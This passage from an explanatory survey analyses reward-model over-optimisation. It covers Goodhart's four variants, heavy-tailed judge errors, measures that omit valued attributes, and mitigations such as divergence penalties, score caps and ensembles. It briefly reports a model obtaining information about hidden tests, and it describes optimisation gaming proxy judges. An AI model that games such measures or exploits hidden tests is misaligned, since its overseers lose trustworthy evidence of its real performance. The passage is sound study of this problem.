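The advantage of the verdict-only judges is less certain. The gold judge also gave only verdicts and came from the same family of models, so it may share their preferences. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from two of the eight settings, it chose stories from models trained on verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5 per cent. If the gold ratings follow the usual Elo scale, they imply that the gold judge would choose those stories about 69 per cent of the time in one setting and 82 in the other. In one of these settings, 94 per cent of the stories from the model trained on a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

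Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate judge. Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall when training directly on preferences.

Researchers who train with direct gradients usually lack a gold judge and check their results with other learned judges. *VARD* (2025) reports that image generators trained this way without a divergence penalty eventually produced noise-like textures. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares methods more fairly by training each one until its aesthetic score is close to 6 and then comparing the other scores. Its own method maintained those other scores until the aesthetic score passed 7, after which they fell slightly. The results resemble the curves of Gao and colleagues, but nobody can estimate a and b from them without a gold judge.

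### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. People now usually quote a later wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

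Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. An instrument may measure wind speed well in ordinary weather but read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Damage predictions based on its readings would then be too low for the worst storms.

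In causal Goodhart, optimising changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. If a planner puts many windmills where the wind is strongest, they slow the wind. A teacher who alters the marks in the register changes the measure without affecting what the pupils have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. For example, British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

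Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret their curves, attributing part of the early shortfall, which affects a, to noise. They expect the later decline, which b describes, to be mostly extremal. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy will keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. They expected no adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. This assumption may no longer hold, since GPT-5.6 Sol has obtained information about hidden tests.

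### Noise that halves the gain and noise that removes it

The translation metric with an independent error, where luck made up half of the gain, is the simplest case. The measure is M = G + Z, where the truth G and the noise Z both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For an output that scores m, the expected true value is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)) = m/2

The largest of 100 values drawn from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the candidate with the highest M out of 100 has an average M of 3.55 and an average true value of half that, 1.77. Choosing the candidate with the highest true value would give an average of 2.51.

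As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value still rises along with its score, so noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective but never harmful. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause.

Now suppose the measure is exact for 999 outputs in 1,000 and too high by at least 10 for the remaining one. The error is above 100 in one per cent of the flawed cases, and above 1,000 in one per cent of those above 100. The table compares the two kinds of noise.

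| Candidates | Normal noise: score of the winner | Normal noise: true value | Rare large errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.1 |

With 100 candidates, the second measure is better, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is flawed. But 10,000 candidates usually include about ten flawed outputs, and the one with the largest error is chosen. Its true value is close to the average, so selection has almost no benefit.

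The errors in this example are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that, in general, if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

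They also proved that a limit on the divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the original model produces an output scoring 1,000 or more once in a billion times, and a new model does so once in a thousand times. This raises the average score by at least 1, but the divergence is only 0.013. If the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, as in this example, the new model could instead produce outputs scoring a million or more once in a million times. That would raise the average by as much with a divergence of only 0.00003. For a normally distributed score with variance 1, raising the average by 1 requires a divergence of 0.5.

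Kwa and colleagues showed that the true value can grow indefinitely as the penalty on divergence shrinks, provided that it has no upper limit and that the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They therefore examined two real judges, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger judge's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a model could easily exploit. The search could not cover every possible text, so these results are encouraging but not conclusive.

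Light tails don't explain why the true score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the true value, and they give an example of how much this can matter. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge scores outputs below −1 or above 1 exactly but adds normal noise with variance 4 to the mediocre outputs in between. The judge is right on average at every level of quality. But a score above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error as from an excellent output, so the true value of the highest-scoring outputs again falls towards 0.

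El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and finds that how they are linked also matters.

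A simplified version of one of its cases shows how. The true value G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows one with mean 1/G, so worse outputs tend to have larger errors. The error is light-tailed for any given G, but overall the chance of an error above x is 1/(1 + x), which is a heavy tail. Outputs with an error of 99 have an average true value of only 0.02. Choosing the highest scores therefore gives worse outputs than choosing at random, which is the strong form. A developer needs to know how often a judge makes extreme errors and on which outputs, as well as how large its errors usually are.

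### Measures that omit something people value

A measure can also fail without noise, because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. People value all of them, but the measure includes only some. The measure rises whenever one of its attributes rises, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

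To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum at the end. The system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the measure, so optimisation could not have finished.

For example, a programming assistant has 10 hours to divide between making code work and documenting it. The true value is the square root of the hours spent making code work plus the square root of the hours spent documenting it, but the measure counts only working code.

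| Hours on working code | Hours on documentation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant uses its two spare hours, and everyone benefits. After that it can improve the measure only by taking time from the documentation, and the true measure ends up lower than it started. If the value of documentation were logarithmic in the hours spent on it, the loss would have no limit, because a logarithm falls without limit as the hours approach zero. A second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which over-optimisation is certain.

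Some real cases are similar. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that image generators trained only to include the right objects often simplified the picture and left out the background. The pull requests in METR's 2025 study passed the tests, but most lacked good documentation.

Other results don't fit the theorem. Training Flow-GRPO on PickScore also raised two other judges' scores, and FGN's forecasts for whole regions improved although it learned from each place separately. The theorem assumes that no attribute can be improved without making another worse, but an ordinary network usually has many faults whose repair would improve several attributes at once. The theorem also describes the end of optimisation, and developers stop long before then. It is therefore more useful as a warning about continued optimisation than as a prediction of what a short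 training run will do.

Adding the missing attributes may not be enough to repair the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to a system whose objective includes every attribute people care about. It finds conditions under which the state the system ranks highest can be the one people like least.

### Limiting, updating and combining measures

Every curve that rises and then falls is evidence for limiting optimisation, but results differ on whether a penalty works better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports a similar result for images, with the same faults appearing later but at about the same reward. But Liu and colleagues got better pictures with a penalty at equal reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their result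 may be sensitive to the settings, so a developer should probably try both methods.

A limit can also be too strict. Raychev and colleagues reduced the strength of the pull towards the original model from 0.1 to 0.002, and the weakest pull gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 against 357 for the strongest. Aouad and colleagues' model suggests that the divergence should grow with log M. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would then justify between three and ten times as many candidates. The right starting point still depends on the judge, so someone has to check the results with fresh human ratings.

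Kwa and colleagues suggest capping the score if its errors may be heavy-tailed. With a cap of 4, producing a flawed output once in a thousand times adds at most about 0.004 to the average, so rare flawed outputs no longer bring a large gain. A cap would not fix the choice among 10,000 candidates in the table above, because all the flawed outputs would tie at the cap. It can also do harm where extreme values are real. For example, if a trading program's rewards are capped, all losses beyond the cap are penalized equally, however large they are.

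Developers can also update the measure by retraining the judge on new labels. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k and a and b stay the same, the curve for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d to the true score, and adding that much again takes two more rounds. Retraining does not reduce the part of the shortfall that affects a, such as ordinary noise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the analysis revealed these diminishing gains, but Gao and colleagues derived them from their assumptions and did not run the experiment.

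Averaging several judges reduces noise if their errors are independent. In the example with 100 candidates and normal noise, using four such judges instead of one raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them, four judges raise it only to 1.97, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 2.05. Judges with a common origin, such as PickScore and HPSv2, are likely to share errors.

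Aouad and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Explicit Critic Guidance* trains on several rewards at once, each measuring something different, to protect qualities that a single reward would leave out.

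Using a larger judge was the most dependable improvement in these experiments. It lowered b in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter writer turned out better when trained with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge than with any smaller judge. Among the judges that reasoned first, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.
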